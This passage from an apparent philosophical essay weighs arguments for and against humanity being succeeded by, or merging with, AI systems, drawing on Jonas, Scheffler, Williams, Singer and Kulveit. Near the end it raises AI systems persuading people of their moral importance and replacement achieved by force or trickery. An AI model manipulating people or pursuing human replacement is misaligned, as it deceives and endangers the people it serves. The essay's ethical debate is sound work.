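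Cohen's preference for keeping existing valuable things seems about right for humanity's successors as well. It has limits, so a big enough improvement could outweigh it. But we could usually make the improvement and keep what we already have, just as a museum with more bronze could cast a new statue without melting an old one. A universe with room for a trillion machines would also have room for some people.

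Whether merging with machines would destroy what we value about humanity depends on what we mean by the word. *‘Humanity’*, a later paper by Finneron-Burns, points out that writers on extinction often use it as if it meant a collective entity, independent of its members. Her example is Frick's scenario in which people continue to exist, but each generation starts from scratch, unaware that any came before it. Frick says that the species survives while much of what we mean by humanity is lost. If so, humanity must consist partly of memory and tradition. Half-mechanical descendants who still read Homer might then preserve more of humanity than biological people who had forgotten everything.

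Another question is how much the survival of humanity should count against other things. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that any view like Frick's will sometimes conflict with the welfare of future lives and has no plausible way to settle the conflict. Suppose successors would be 10 per cent happier than people, or twice as happy. At what point should humanity give way? Fanciullo thinks we should avoid the problem by caring only about welfare. But then we would have no objection to being replaced by happier machines, and many people will find that harder to accept than an imprecise trade-off like the ones we already make between friendship and money.

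### A duty that there be people

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that humanity's existence should not be traded for anything. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he wrote that our first duty to the future is to make sure that there are people in it. His reason was that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for anything, and that the world ought to contain beings who can. He didn't think we owe this duty to future people themselves, because nobody has a right to be born. He accepted that people may risk their own lives for a cause, but thought they may never risk the existence of humankind.

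On this view, dying out would be wrong even if everybody voted for it. But it is hard to see how the ability to take responsibility could create a duty to keep humanity in existence. Being able to keep promises doesn't oblige anyone to make them, and if nobody existed, nobody would be neglecting a duty. If the ability is what matters, a machine that could really take responsibility might also satisfy the duty. Jonas, like the enactivists, thought that only living organisms have anything at stake, so he would probably have denied that a machine could take responsibility.

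### What the living need from the future

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a reason to care about future people that doesn't depend on any duty to them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks whether you would still spend your life looking for a cure for cancer if you knew that you would live to a normal old age but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. He then considers a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early in this case, but Scheffler expects that people would still lose interest in much of what they do.

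Most of us get on with our lives despite knowing that we will die. If Scheffler is right, many of us would cope less well with the news that strangers would never be born. He supports this with thought experiments, not data, and some people would surely carry on as before. But his claim is a serious problem for Shiller, whose third premise applies only if we would sacrifice comparatively little. The last generation could lose a great deal if childlessness took the point out of their work.

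Shiller answers that the last people would have their artificial progeny for company. Danaher goes further in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful because human-like lives would continue after our deaths. This is the future that Scheffler says we rely on, but with machines living in it instead of people.

Intelligent successors could take over some human activities but not others. A mathematician could leave her unfinished proof to a machine, as she might now leave it to a student. A cancer researcher couldn't hand on his project this way, because there would soon be no patients. For someone who has spent her life teaching children the songs of her village, it might matter a lot whether the successors sang them for pleasure or only stored them on a disk. Merging with machines would preserve more of these activities than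 childlessness would, since people could pass the songs on to descendants who changed slowly enough to go on caring about them.

### The human prejudice

Many supporters of succession think preferring human beings is a form of bigotry. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for worrying about what digital minds would do to people. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word in his writing about animals, where he compared favouring one's own species to racism and sexism.

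Bernard Williams replied to the charge that favoring human beings is a prejudice like racism in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He agreed that human beings have no special importance from the point of view of the universe, but only because the universe has no point of view. He thought we could care about each other without that kind of importance. He also thought the comparison with racism was misleading. Racists seldom give "he's white" as their whole reason. They make up stories about intelligence or honesty because they know they need some further reason. But "she's a human being" often works as a reason by itself, for example when someone is drowning.

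Williams then imagined benevolent, fair and far-sighted aliens who know a great deal about us and conclude that this part of the universe won't improve until they remove us. If we can't fault their reasoning, must we agree to go? He thought the only question left at that point was "Which side are you on?"

Singer answered that people ask the same question in racial conflicts, where loyalty to one's own side doesn't justify doing wrong. His objection is good if Williams meant that species membership can justify anything. It wouldn't justify torturing a harmless conscious machine, for instance. But the aliens are asking us to disappear, not to stop mistreating them, and people can refuse to disappear without claiming to be better than anyone else.

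Williams's question fits the killing case best because the sides are clear. In the childlessness case, people choose not to have children, so nobody is attacking them. In the merging case, it may be hard to tell the sides apart. One commenter on *Alignment and succession* feels no closer to humans living 10,000 years from now than to AI systems of the same period, since neither group is likely to share the commenter's values. Other people do feel closer to their distant descendants. Williams gives neither them nor the commenter a reason to feel differently.

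### Who gets to decide?

Kulveit focuses more on why people are starting to believe the arguments for succession than on whether those arguments are sound. He thinks people who build AI are under psychological strain because they know the arguments that AI could be disastrous but also want to see themselves as heroes. The idea that our replacement would be a noble step forward removes this strain. He therefore expects the idea to spread whether or not it is true, helped by older ideas about progress and by comparisons between AI systems and children.

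In the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, one reader objected that you could say much the same about people who fear AI, some of whom may enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. Kulveit replied that the ethics is so hard that people can find deep-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he means. The reader is right that explaining why people believe something doesn't refute it, and whether Shiller's premises are true doesn't depend on why he wrote them.

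But Kulveit also gives direct arguments. He notices that people defend the modest claim that *some* succession might one day be good, then talk as if they had defended the one we are likely to get. An AI system that persuades people of its moral importance may only have become good at persuasion. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so he expects that replacement would take force or trickery. He thinks human beings could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do that before making such a choice.

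A rough calculation supports waiting. Suppose that our successors would flourish for a million years if they were conscious, that their existence would have no value if they weren't, and that we are 90 per cent sure they would be. Delaying by 1,000 years to investigate would lose a thousandth of the possible benefit, even if we ignored the value of human lives in the meantime. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success from 90 to 90.1 per cent. Human extinction can't easily be reversed if the machines turn out to feel nothing.

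The calculation assumes that we can wait. Kulveit quotes an essay in which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil claim that our only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution or let others start it. If they are right, nobody is really choosing succession for humanity, and the freely chosen kind that Shiller and Sutton recommend becomes less likely. People would give up their place, even if most wanted to keep it, because a competitor might otherwise develop the technology first.
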